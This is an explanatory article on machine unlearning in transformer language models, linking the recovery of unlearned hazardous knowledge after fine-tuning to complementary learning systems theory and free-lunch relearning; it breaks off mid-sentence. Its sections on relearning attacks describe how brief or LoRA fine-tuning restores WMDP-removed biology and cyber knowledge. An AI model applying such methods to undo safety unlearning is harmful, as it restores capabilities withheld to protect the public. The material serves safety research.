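# Fast and slow learning in transformers, and why unlearned knowledge comes back

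## Unlearning, editing and fine-tuning in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. Its knowledge of chemistry, history or a named person depends mostly on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge while leaving the rest intact. Researchers have tried it on knowledge that could help someone make a pathogen or break into a computer network, and on personal or copyrighted text. Editing is a small, targeted change to the weights that replaces one stored fact with another.

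After unlearning, a model often fails questions about the hazardous subject, then answers them again after a little more training. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024), one model scored 64.4% on a test of hazardous biology before unlearning, 29.9% after it (guessing would give 25%) and 62.4% after brief fine-tuning.

Training can teach a model almost anything, so the return of an unlearned fact needs explaining only when the model was not retrained on that fact. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on the rest, choosing facts that could not be guessed from one another. Accuracy on those held-out facts recovered to 88% of its level before unlearning, so most of the knowledge must have survived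 in the weights. Complementary learning systems theory, which holds that the brain stores memories in a fast system and a slow one, offers one way to think about how that could happen.

### The parts of a transformer

A model's weights stay the same from one question to the next. Its activations, the numbers it computes from a particular input, last only as long as the computation needs them. The context window is the span of text the model can take in at once, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A fact can enter an answer either from the weights or from the text in the context window. Unlearning normally acts on the weights, so a user can restore a missing fact for the length of a conversation by pasting it into the prompt. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists this as a limit on even successful unlearning.

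Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, and a stack of layers then adds further vectors to it (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Because layers only add to the stream, information stays there until a later layer cancels it (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, 2021).

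Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. Attention moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads working in parallel, and the output of one head at token $i$ is

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O, \qquad a_i = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{x_i W_Q W_K^{\top} X_{\le i}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right).$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at token $j$, $X_{\le i}$ stacks the streams up to token $i$, $d_h$ is the dimension of the head, and softmax turns scores into positive weights that sum to one. Elhage and colleagues stressed that this computation has two separable parts. The query-key projections (QK), $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determine how much weight each token gets. The value-output projections (VO, though many papers write OV), $W_V$ and $W_O$, determine what each token contributes.

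The feed-forward layers (MLP) work on one token at a time:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = g(xW_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}} = \sum_u n_u\, w_{\text{out},u}.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{in}}$ acts as a pattern detector. When $x$ matches pattern $u$, the nonlinear function $g$ gives a large activation $n_u$, and the layer adds the corresponding row of $W_{\text{out}}$ to the stream. This is roughly a lookup table with approximate matching. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an idealized example in which one neuron responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, another stands for "in San Francisco", and a single large weight between them stores the fact. An attention head can then carry "San Francisco" to the end of the sentence, where the model has to produce it. Real networks are messier, but intervention experiments suggest that such facts enter the stream mainly through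 the MLP layers.

A normalization layer rescales the vector before each block and again before the final prediction. The common RMS version, which Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) analyse in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, divides a vector by its length and multiplies it by the square root of its dimension $d$:

$$\text{RMS}(h) = \sqrt{d}\;\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}.$$

Normalization always produces a vector of the same length, so increasing the size of one component shrinks the others. For example, (3, 4) normalizes to about (0.85, 1.13). If the second entry rises to 40, the result is about (0.11, 1.41). The first entry is still 3 before normalization, but the next layer receives only an eighth of its previous value. Information can therefore become very hard to use even though it is still present.

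### Pretraining, fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge. A large model trains on trillions of tokens, and at each token the loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning repeats this procedure from the pretrained weights on a much smaller data set, for instance to turn a text predictor into an assistant. Most unlearning is also fine-tuning, but with an unusual loss. In relearning, an experimenter fine-tunes an unlearned model and measures how much of the knowledge returns.

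For a matrix in an MLP layer the change has a simple form, which Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) use in *RepSelect*:

$$\Delta W = \sum_t g_t \otimes a_t,$$

where $a_t$ is the activation that enters the matrix at token $t$, $g_t$ is the gradient at its output, and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. A change that one text causes will therefore also act on any other text with similar activations. Training on one subject can alter answers about another, for better or worse.

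Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper method that Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, freezes the original matrix $W$ and trains a correction made of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the inner dimension of $BA$ (its rank) is 8, the adapter has 65,536 numbers to train, against about 16.8 million in the full matrix. Yet *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that LoRA recovered an unlearned model's knowledge faster and more effectively than full fine-tuning, which suggests that reversing the unlearning takes only a low-dimensional change.

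### What the unlearning methods push on

Much of the work on hazardous knowledge measures success with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Experts wrote its 3,668 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry to cover material closely related to dangerous knowledge without revealing the most sensitive parts. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge, but a high-scoring model isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

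An unlearning experiment needs a forget set, the data to be unlearned, and a retain set, the data on which performance must not drop. A relearning test adds a relearn set for later fine-tuning, which should not overlap with the questions used for scoring. For the biology part of WMDP, Sondej and colleagues used 567 forget items, 1,000 retain items, 282 relearn items and 95 separate items for scoring.

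Gradient difference takes the ordinary training loss and reverses its sign on the forget set:

$$\mathcal{L} = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}.$$

It pushes down the probability of the forget texts and pushes up the probability of the retain texts, with $\alpha$ setting the balance. At $\alpha = 0$ it becomes plain gradient ascent. The trouble is that $-\log p$ has no upper limit, so the loss can go on "improving" as $p$ approaches zero, and the damage spreads to everything else the model does. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, describe negative preference optimization (NPO) as a variant that slows this collapse:

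$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 + r^{\beta})\big].$$

Here $r$ is the current model's probability for the unwanted text divided by the original model's, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds to that ratio. When $r$ is close to zero, the loss is almost flat, so its gradient is small.

Maximizing entropy gives the model a definite target on the forget set. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, write it as

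$$\mathcal{L} = L_{\text{uniform}} + L_{\text{retain}},$$

where $L_{\text{uniform}}$ measures how far the model's predictions are from a uniform distribution. The ideal result on a forget text is that every token in the vocabulary gets the same probability, so the output carries no information about the answer. Like gradient difference, this method acts on the outputs, and the internal changes are whatever gradient descent happens to find.

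Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced together with WMDP, acts on activations inside the network. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\!\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f} \lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,u \rVert^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\!\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r} \lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - M_{\text{old}}(t) \rVert^2\right].$$

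$M(t)$ is the activation at one chosen layer for token $t$, before (old) or after (new) the change, and $L_f$ and $L_r$ are the lengths of the forget text $x_f$ and the retain text $x_r$. The vector $u$ is a fixed random direction, and $c$ sets how far to push the activations along it. Training moves the activations on forget texts toward $c\,u$ and keeps those on retain texts near their old values. For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues computed the loss at layer 7 and changed only MLP weights in that layer and the two before it. They attribute the effect to later layers being unable to process such large activations. Normalization may well contribute, because it shrinks the rest of the vector when the random component is large.

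RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. RMU was much less precise on subjects close to the one being unlearned. When Li and colleagues used it to unlearn law, accuracy on jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. They also found that RMU worked better with general Wikipedia text as the retain set than with text from neighbouring subjects, which tended to make the model relearn what it was unlearning.

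Which method works best depends on the task. Lee and colleagues trained small models on arithmetic, then tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. Maximizing entropy left accuracy at 80% on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division, while RMU left it at 62% and 6.8%.

### Suppression and removal

A low score after unlearning can mean that the knowledge was suppressed, so the model no longer shows it but the weights still carry it, or that it was removed, so the weights no longer carry information about the answer. Deeb and Roger illustrate the difference with the founding year of the World Health Organization, 1948. Suppose the training data had said 1949 instead. After true removal, the weights would not be predictably different in the two cases. A model that merely declines to give the year would fail this test, because its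 weights would still depend on which date was in the training data.

Ren and colleagues classify unlearning methods by their intended effect. Gradient ascent and its variants are meant to remove knowledge, while RMU is meant to suppress it. But they review evidence that methods meant to remove knowledge often behave as if they only suppress it. Li and colleagues, who introduced RMU, found that simple classifiers could not recover the answers from the model's activations, which they took as a sign that the model had changed substantially. They also allowed that a method that modifies three layers "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

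The usual standard for true removal is an oracle model, which is trained from scratch without the unwanted data. Building one at full scale means filtering the whole pretraining corpus and repeating pretraining, so researchers mostly use small ones. Lee and colleagues trained one model on English and Korean text and an oracle on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model until its outputs matched the oracle's almost exactly, but it still relearned Korean much faster than the oracle learned it.

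Removing a capability also differs from deleting a person's data. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people request erasure of their personal data. In that case the forget set is exactly the records to be erased, the retain set is the rest of the training data, and the goal is a model equivalent to one that never saw those records. For a hazardous capability, nobody can list every relevant document, so both sets are samples and the unlearning has to generalize beyond them. Li and colleagues therefore used a collection of research papers as the forget set for biology and kept the WMDP questions for testing.

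### Who can train the model

Whether suppression is good enough depends largely on who can change the weights. If a company serves a model over the internet and only lets users send prompts, they cannot fine-tune it to recover the unlearned knowledge. Li and colleagues designed RMU for this setting and left fine-tuning outside their threat model, reasoning that the company can always unlearn last, just before serving. When they fine-tuned an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget set, its performance recovered, and they concluded that RMU does not reduce the risk from models with public weights.

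Once a model's weights are public, anyone can run that fine-tuning, and the developer cannot recall the copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that users can also switch off external safeguards such as content filters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) estimates that adversarial fine-tuning takes dozens of steps, while the Singapore Consensus estimates several hundred against the best methods built to resist it. Both estimates are far below the number of steps used in pretraining.

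Companies that keep their weights private but sell fine-tuning can partly guard against relearning. They can screen customers' data for the forbidden subject, but *Rethinking Benign Relearning* traces much of the recovery to sentences that resemble the forgotten ones in syntax, whatever their topic, so a topic filter would miss them. They can also repeat the unlearning, but they would have to do so after every customer's job.

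Even without an attacker, a developer can undo unlearning by accident by post-training the model afterwards. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) put unlearned models through standard post-training on 250 million tokens. Models that had scored low on WMDP returned close to the level of the original model after the same training.

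## Complementary learning systems theory

Complementary learning systems theory began as an explanation of amnesia. Damage to the hippocampus, a small region deep in the brain, can wipe out recent memories but spare old ones. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) traced this pattern to a problem that artificial neural networks also have, which is that learning something new quickly can destroy existing knowledge.

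### Recent memories lost, remote ones spared

The region is the hippocampus and the tissue around it. In 1957 William Scoville and Brenda Milner described a patient known as HM, from whom surgeons had removed large parts of this region on both sides of the brain. HM could hardly form new memories of facts and events, and he had also lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation. His intelligence was intact, and he seemed to remember earlier periods normally. Patients with such damage can still learn skills over several sessions, such as reading mirror-reversed print, so some kinds of learning don't need the hippocampus.

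In some severe cases the memory loss reaches back 15 years or more, and it is milder for older memories. A simple explanation could be that the brain stores each experience twice from the start, once in the hippocampus, where the trace fades quickly, and once elsewhere, where it fades slowly. Losing the hippocampus would then matter less for old memories because their hippocampal traces had already mostly faded. But then an animal without a hippocampus should never remember an older event better than a recent one.

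Kim and Fanselow (1992) gave rats 15 pairings of a tone with a shock in an unfamiliar chamber, then destroyed the hippocampus 1, 7, 14 or 28 days later. Back in the chamber, the rats that had surgery after one day showed hardly any fear, and fear increased with the delay before surgery. The memory must have grown stronger somewhere outside the hippocampus before the surgery. Neuroscientists call this consolidation, the process by which a new memory becomes stable and, in the brain, depends less and less on the hippocampus.

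The evidence from monkeys is weaker. Zola-Morgan and Squire (1990) taught monkeys which object in each of 100 pairs hid a reward, then removed the hippocampus from some of them. Those monkeys chose correctly a little over 60% of the time on pairs learned a week before surgery and about 70% on pairs learned 11 weeks before. Guessing would give 50%. The older memories survived better, as the theory predicts, but the data are noisy.

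Old memories seem to depend on the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. McClelland and colleagues asked why the brain doesn't put new memories there immediately, and why the transfer takes so long.

### Catastrophic interference

Their answer starts from an experiment that Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen published in 1989. People learn a list of word pairs such as "locomotive–dishtowel", then a second list that pairs the same first words with new partners, such as "locomotive–banana". They forget some of the first list but still recall more than half of it, even after their learning of the second list has levelled off. McCloskey and Cohen trained a small neural network on the same task. It lost almost all of the first list before it got a single item on the second list right. They called this catastrophic interference.

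The network stores both lists in the same weights, so a change that makes "banana" more likely after "locomotive" alters the connections that used to produce "dishtowel", and nothing in the second list preserves the old answers. One remedy is to represent each item with a few units that no other item uses. But Robert French pointed out in 1991 that if two items share no units, nothing the network learns about one can help with the other.

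A network by David Rumelhart illustrates how large that drawback is. Its inputs are a concept and a relation, such as "robin" and "can", and it must activate every correct completion, here "grow", "move" and "fly". The facts cover eight living things: two trees, two flowers, two birds and two fish. McClelland and colleagues trained the network for 500 passes through these facts, in small steps and with all the concepts mixed together. Each concept activates a pattern over eight internal units. After 25 passes, the similarities between these patterns were nearly random. After 200, the patterns separated plants from animals, and after 500 they reflected the whole hierarchy, with the two birds close together and nearer to the fish than to the trees. The training did not specify this arrangement. Further training on the fact that a sparrow is a bird, mixed in with the old facts, was then enough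 for the network to produce the other correct completions for "sparrow".

Next they taught the trained network about penguins, which are birds but swim and can't fly. In one run, which they called focused learning, they repeatedly presented only the penguin facts. The network learned them quickly, but it began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as things that swim and don't fly. Its answers about fish got slightly better, since fish do swim, but its answers about birds got much worse. In the other run, called interleaved learning, they mixed the penguin facts with everything the network already knew. The learning rate was the same, but the penguin facts took many more presentations to learn because training on the other animals kept cancelling part of each change. The older knowledge was almost undamaged, and the network learned to represent the penguin as a bird that swims.

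The interference from the penguin was milder than in the word lists, where the second list contradicted every answer in the first.

### A fast component and a slow one

McClelland and colleagues proposed that the brain solves the problem by dividing learning between two systems. The neocortex learns slowly. It represents related things with overlapping patterns of activity, and each experience changes its connections only slightly, so it can gradually pick up what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus gives each event its own pattern, so it can store a single event in a few exposures.

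An event first produces a widespread pattern of activity in the neocortex. Pathways into the hippocampus compress that pattern, and a small set of hippocampal neurons responds to this particular combination of elements. The connections among those neurons strengthen quickly. Later, a fragment of the event can reactivate the whole hippocampal pattern, and return pathways then rebuild the original activity in the neocortex. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) gives the example of an animal meeting a lion at a watering hole. After a single encounter, seeing the place again should remind the animal of the lion, but the encounter should not change everything the animal knows about watering holes.

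The separate patterns depend on sparse activity, meaning few neurons fire at a time. If each event activates a random 20% of the neurons, two events will share about 20% of their active neurons, compared with about 1% if each event activates a random 1%. O'Reilly and Norman, in *Hippocampal and neocortical contributions to memory*, point out that firing is much sparser in the hippocampus than in the neocortex. Recordings from rats in an eight-arm maze fit this. A typical neuron in one hippocampal region fired only in particular places, while a typical neuron in the entorhinal cortex, through which most signals reach the hippocampus, fired across much of the maze.

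The hippocampus also trains the neocortex. It reactivates stored events during rest and sleep, and each replay slightly changes the cortical connections. Replays of a new event are mixed with other experiences and memories, so the neocortex gets interleaved training even though events happen one after another. Removing the hippocampus, as in the lesion experiments, ends the replays, and the neocortex keeps only what it has learned by then.

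In 1995 the evidence for replay came mainly from within the hippocampus. Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton had found that hippocampal neurons that were active together while a rat explored a place were active together again when it slept afterward, but not when it had slept beforehand. Later recordings, which Kumaran and colleagues review, showed that the replays run about 20 times faster than the original events and coincide with replay in parts of the neocortex. Interrupting the bursts of activity that carry the replays impaired consolidation in rats. Researchers still don't know how the brain chooses which old memories to mix in. The hippocampus might replay other recent events, or events related to the new one, or the neocortex might generate typical patterns from what it already knows.

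### Why one learner can't be both fast and accurate

The brain could avoid all this machinery if a single system could learn quickly and still keep an accurate picture of the world. A simple case shows the difficulty. Suppose a learner has to estimate an average from one observation at a time. After each observation $x$ it moves its estimate $m$ part of the way toward it:

$$m \leftarrow m + \epsilon\,(x - m).$$

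The learning rate $\epsilon$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\epsilon = 1$, the learner uses only its latest observation. At lower values, it keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent observations.

Even after long training the estimate goes on jittering, because each observation pulls it about. Since the new estimate is $(1-\epsilon)m + \epsilon x$, independent observations with variance $\sigma^2$ give it a variance $V$ that settles where

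$$V = (1-\epsilon)^2 V + \epsilon^2\sigma^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = \frac{\epsilon}{2-\epsilon}\,\sigma^2.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the variance is 0.33 times that of the data, equivalent to averaging three observations. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, it is 0.005 times, equivalent to averaging 199.

The slow learner is a poor witness to any single event, however. An observation enters the estimate with weight $\epsilon$, and after $k$ further observations it has faded to

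$$\epsilon\,(1-\epsilon)^k.$$

At $\epsilon = 0.5$, the latest event makes up half of the estimate, but its weight halves with every new observation. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, its weight starts at 1% and takes 69 observations to halve. Six observations after the event, it counts for more in the slow learner than in the fast one, although it counts for very little in either.

This kind of fast learner therefore can't retain what it learns. The hippocampus avoids this problem by storing events in separate patterns, so a new event mostly doesn't overwrite the old ones. A single event changes the slow system only a little, so replay presents it many times.

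McClelland and colleagues gave a second reason for small steps. In a multilayer network, the best change to one weight depends on the values of all the others. A gradient gives the effect of only a very small change, so if many weights move far at once, they can undo one another's effects.

They also suggested that the best learning rate may change over a lifetime. To keep an exact average of its observations, a learner should use a rate of $1/n$ for the $n$th one, so the rate starts high and then falls. A young neocortex might likewise learn quickly and slow down later. They thought this might help explain why people remember almost nothing of their first years, since the cortical code would change so much that early hippocampal traces no longer matched it.

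### When the neocortex learns quickly

An experiment in *Schemas and Memory Consolidation* (Tse et al., 2007) seemed to contradict the theory. Rats tasted a flavoured food in a start box, then had to dig for more of it at the one place in an arena where it was buried. They needed weeks to learn six pairs of flavour and place. The experimenters then introduced two new pairs in a single session and, two days later, destroyed the hippocampus in some of the rats. After recovery, those rats remembered both the new pairs and the old ones. Two days had been enough for consolidation, but the theory had led people to expect it to take weeks.

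This worked only in the familiar arena. In a new one, even healthy rats learned new pairs slowly. Rats without a hippocampus also failed to learn any further pairs in the familiar arena, so the neocortex still needed the hippocampus for new learning. In 2011 the same group found that new pairs switched on genes linked to changes in connections within the neocortex much more strongly in the familiar arena than in an unfamiliar one. The group took the tissue less than an hour and a half after the animals had been in the arena.

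McClelland (2013), in *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems*, replied by revisiting the 1995 penguin simulation, which had taught the network something that conflicted with what it knew. When McClelland instead taught the network about a trout (with the properties of a typical fish) or a cardinal (with those of a typical bird), it learned quickly and with little interference, even without interleaving. McClelland used the same learning rate as for the penguin.

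The difference is whether the corrections agree. Every fact about the trout pushes the network's internal pattern toward the one it already uses for fish, and once it gets there the rest of the network produces the right answers. The penguin facts push partly toward birds and partly toward fish. McClelland measured this agreement by dividing the net change in the weights leading to the internal pattern by the sum of all the separate changes. The ratio was 0.93 when the new animal fitted. It was 0.27 for invented items with impossible combinations, such as a plant that is also a fish, because most of the changes cancelled out.

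The trout example shows that the network model doesn't always imply slow consolidation, but it is a very easy case. The trout had no feature that distinguished it from a fish the network had already learned, so the network had little to learn except where to place it. Most new facts fit only partly with what a network has already learned.

McClelland, McNaughton and Lampinen (2020), in *Integration of new information in memory*, took up that mixed case with a simpler network whose learning they could describe exactly. Its knowledge divides into independent dimensions, such as the difference between plants and animals or between birds and fish. If a dimension accounts for an amount $s$ of the structure in the data, and the network has so far learned an amount $a(0)$ of it, then after time $t$ it has learned

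$$a(t) = \frac{s\,\exp(2st/\tau)}{\exp(2st/\tau) + s/a(0) - 1},$$

where $\tau$ depends on the learning rate. Learning is slow at first, then speeds up, then levels off at $s$. Take a dimension with $s = 2$. If the network starts with almost none of it, at $a(0) = 0.001$, it needs $1.9\,\tau$ to learn half. If it starts with a quarter, at $a(0) = 0.5$, it needs only $0.27\,\tau$. What the network already knows can make learning about seven times faster while the learning rate stays the same.

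They then taught the network about a sparrowhawk, which is small like the sparrow, fierce like the hawk, and has one feature of its own. The network already knew the other two birds, and it quickly learned that the sparrowhawk was an animal and a bird. To tell the three birds apart, it had to learn a new dimension, which it did only after a delay, and until then it partly confused them. An item like this can be interleaved mostly with the other birds, with few trees or flowers, so integrating it takes less replay.

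Kumaran and colleagues therefore reworded the theory to describe the speed of cortical learning as "prior-knowledge dependent, rather than being slow per se". They also revised the role of the hippocampus, which the original theory had limited to particular events. People who have learned that A goes with B and B with C can often infer a link between A and C within a single session, and the hippocampus contributes to this. Kumaran and colleagues favour the explanation that the hippocampus stores the two pairs separately and activates both when people are asked about the link, though the evidence doesn't rule out that it stores a combined memory.

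### Does the hippocampus stay involved?

In 1997, Lynn Nadel, who had contributed to the early formulation of complementary learning systems theory, and Morris Moscovitch proposed an alternative called multiple trace theory. It holds that recalling an event in detail always requires the hippocampus, however long ago the event happened. Each recollection adds another trace there, so older memories tend to have more traces and are more likely to survive partial damage. That would produce the same gradient without any transfer to the neocortex. General facts can still become independent of the hippocampus, because the neocortex extracts them from many episodes.

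McClelland and colleagues did not make this distinction between events and facts. Someone at a grandfather's birthday party might have watched Neil Armstrong step onto the moon. If later replays of the memory include the party, the neocortex will eventually store that too. If they include only Armstrong's words, the person will remember the words and forget the party. On this account, memories of events lose detail because the details rarely come up again.

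Multiple trace theory predicts that a person who has lost the whole hippocampus will have lost the detail of events from every period of life, while the 1995 theory predicts that memories of well-rehearsed old events will survive. The experiments behind the 1995 theory can't show which prediction is right. A rat that freezes in a chamber may or may not be recalling the shock, and the human study that McClelland and colleagues modelled tested facts about old television shows. Both theories predict that the neocortex can eventually support factual knowledge without the hippocampus.

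### What makes a memory durable

Durability is how well stored knowledge survives later training on something else. In the 1995 theory, a memory lasts if the neocortex learns it before the hippocampus loses it. McClelland and colleagues wrote this race as two equations. The strength of the hippocampal trace, $S_h$, decays at a rate $D_h$ per day, and the cortical trace, $S_c$, grows with each replay:

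$$S_h(t) = S_h(0)\,\exp(-D_h t), \qquad \Delta S_c = C\,S_h\,(1 - S_c) - D_c\,S_c.$$

Here $C$ is the replay frequency times the cortical learning rate, and $D_c$ is the rate at which the neocortex forgets. Fitting the equations to experiments gave the hippocampal trace a half-life of about three days for a rat's memory of which food another rat had eaten, two weeks for a rat's memory of the place where it was shocked, and nearly two years for people's memory of television shows.

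Leaving out cortical forgetting, and starting with nothing in the neocortex, the most that can ever get across is approximately

$$1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{C\,S_h(0)}{D_h}\right).$$

The fitted values for the rats' fear of the chamber ($C = 0.04$, $S_h(0) = 0.8$, $D_h = 0.05$) give 0.47. Doubling either the number of replays or the duration of the hippocampal trace would raise that to 0.72. Older memories benefit from their age only because there has been more time to replay them.

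Importance can help a memory reach the neocortex before its hippocampal trace fades. Strong or repeated experiences leave traces that decay more slowly, and Kumaran and colleagues argue that the brain also replays significant events out of proportion to how often they happen. For example, a child who has met many friendly dogs and one dangerous one needs to remember the dangerous one. Fit with existing knowledge also matters. The neocortex needs few replays to learn what an event shares with others but many more to learn its arbitrary details, and the hippocampal trace often fades before then.

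A well-consolidated memory can survive the loss of the hippocampus, but new learning can still damage it because it shares cortical connections with other knowledge. The Rumelhart network, for example, had been trained on facts about birds for 500 passes before focused training on the penguin damaged that knowledge. Old knowledge in the slow component stays intact when new learning is consistent with it, or when the old material keeps appearing alongside the new.

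## Why relearning a few items can restore the others

Relearning part of what a network has forgotten can bring back the rest, even when the two parts are unrelated. Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski first described this effect in a small neural network in 1986, but did not analyse it. Researchers now call it free-lunch learning, because unpractised items also improve. It is the closest precedent for the held-out recovery that Deeb and Roger found in language models, where retraining on some unlearned facts brought back others. The effect is simple enough in small networks to work out by hand.

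### Blurring and deblurring old memories

Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, gave each connection in a network two weights. The slow weight $s$ changes gradually and holds long-term knowledge. The fast weight $f$ changes more quickly but keeps decaying toward zero, so it reflects only recent training. The network computes with their sum, $w = s + f$. Leaving out momentum, each training step is

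$$s \leftarrow s - \epsilon_s \frac{\partial E}{\partial w}, \qquad f \leftarrow (1-h)\left(f - \epsilon_f \frac{\partial E}{\partial w}\right),$$

where $E$ is the error, $\epsilon_f$ is larger than $\epsilon_s$, and $h$ is the rate of decay, here 1% per step.

The network had 10 input units, 100 hidden units and 10 output units, and it learned 100 pairs of random 10-bit strings over 1,300 passes. By then the errors were so small that the fast weights had decayed almost to zero, and the slow weights held all the knowledge. Hinton and Plaut then damaged the network's memory of these pairs by training it on five new random pairs for 400 passes without rehearsing the old ones. When they retrained it on 50 of the original pairs, the other 50 improved very nearly as much in the first few passes. The same happened when they retrained only 10 pairs and tested the other 90.

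The pairs were random, so the retrained ones contained no information about the rest. But the network stored each pair across many connections that it also used for other pairs. Learning the five new pairs had moved the weights away from values that suited all 100 old ones. Retraining on some of the old pairs moved the weights back toward those values, which improved recall of the remaining pairs too.

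Retraining changes the fast weights first, and they settle at values that roughly cancel what the five new pairs did to the slow weights. The sum of the two is then close to the old slow weights, so the network can recall the old pairs again. This repair is temporary, because the network goes back to recalling the five new pairs once the fast weights decay. Hinton and Plaut compared the repair to correcting photographs from an out-of-focus camera. If you photograph a screen whose sharp image you already have, you can work out a correction for the blur, and the same correction will sharpen photographs of other screens.

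Fast weights have long been studied in machine learning, and *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) connects them to a family of transformers. An ordinary transformer has only one trained weight per connection. This doesn't rule out free-lunch learning, since Hinton and Plaut noted that their analysis works equally well when the relearning takes place in the slow weights. Fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter resembles the 1987 arrangement because it adds a quickly trained correction to a frozen matrix. Unlike fast weights, the adapter does not decay, but removing it brings back the unlearned model.

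### Two weights and two lines

Hinton and Plaut explained the effect with a network that has two inputs, one output and no hidden units. Its output is $y = w_a x_a + w_b x_b$. An item is an input paired with its correct output. The combinations of $w_a$ and $w_b$ that give the correct output for one item form a straight line on a graph of $w_a$ against $w_b$. A second item gives a second line, and the network produces the correct output for both items only where the lines cross.

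Suppose the first item has the input (1, 0) and the second has (0.6, 0.8). Both inputs have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. The network has learned both items, and then random noise moves its weights by $(v_a, v_b)$. The squared errors are now

$$v_a^2 \quad\text{for the first item}, \qquad (0.6\,v_a + 0.8\,v_b)^2 \quad\text{for the second.}$$

Gradient descent on the first item moves the weights straight to the nearest point on its line. This resets $w_a$ to its old value and leaves $w_b$ alone, so the error on the second item becomes $(0.8\,v_b)^2$. If the noise has length 1 and is equally likely to point in any direction, $v_a^2$ and $v_b^2$ each average 0.5, and the product $v_a v_b$ averages zero. The expected error on the second item therefore falls from

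$$0.36 \times 0.5 + 0.64 \times 0.5 = 0.50 \qquad\text{to}\qquad 0.64 \times 0.5 = 0.32.$$

Relearning one item removed 36% of the error on the other, because the fraction removed is the square of the cosine of the angle between their inputs. If the inputs were at right angles, relearning one item would not reduce the error on the other.

Relearning the first item helps the second on average, but sometimes it does harm. If the noise is (0.8, −0.6), its two effects on the second item cancel exactly, and that item's error is zero. Relearning the first item corrects one effect but not the other, which raises the second item's error to 0.23. For this pair, a very small step of retraining on the first item helps the second at about 70% of starting points, but relearning the first completely helps at only about 61%. According to Hinton and Plaut, the share falls because the remaining error on the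 first item becomes less predictive of the error on the second as retraining moves the weights toward the first line. The chance that a further step helps therefore falls toward 50%.

They also worked out how much one item should help another in larger networks without hidden units. Their measure was the improvement in item B from a small step of training on item A, divided by the improvement from an equal step on B itself. For random inputs made of zeros and ones, this ratio averages 0.25 whatever the size of the network. Small contributions from many items add up, so with $k$ items retrained the ratio of improvements on an untrained and a retrained item is

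$$\frac{0.25\,k}{1 + 0.25\,(k-1)}.$$

That gives 0.94 for 50 retrained items and 0.77 for 10, which is roughly what the simulation with hidden units had shown.

The result depends on how the inputs are encoded. Strings of zeros and ones have no negative entries, so they all point partly in the same direction. If entries are equally likely to be −1 or 1, long random inputs are almost at right angles to each other, and the amount that relearning one item improves another is inversely proportional to the input's length. But a bigger network can hold more items, so relearning a fixed fraction of them should help about as much as in a smaller network.

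### How much comes back

Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, proved theorems that formalise this picture. They considered a linear network, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, with $n$ weights. The network first learns $n_1 + n_2$ items perfectly, which it can do if $n$ is at least $n_1 + n_2$. Random noise then damages all of them. The noise is isotropic, meaning it favours no direction, and independent of what the network learned. Finally, the network relearns $n_2$ of the items completely. Stone and Jupp asked what happens to the other $n_1$.

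Their first theorem is that the total error on those $n_1$ items is more likely to fall than to rise. The proof is a neat one. Split the noise into a part $m$ that relearning removes and a part $u$ that it leaves, so the network starts out wrong by $u + m$. A network that starts out wrong by $u - m$ is equally likely, and relearning takes it to exactly the same place. For an input $x$, the average of the two starting errors is

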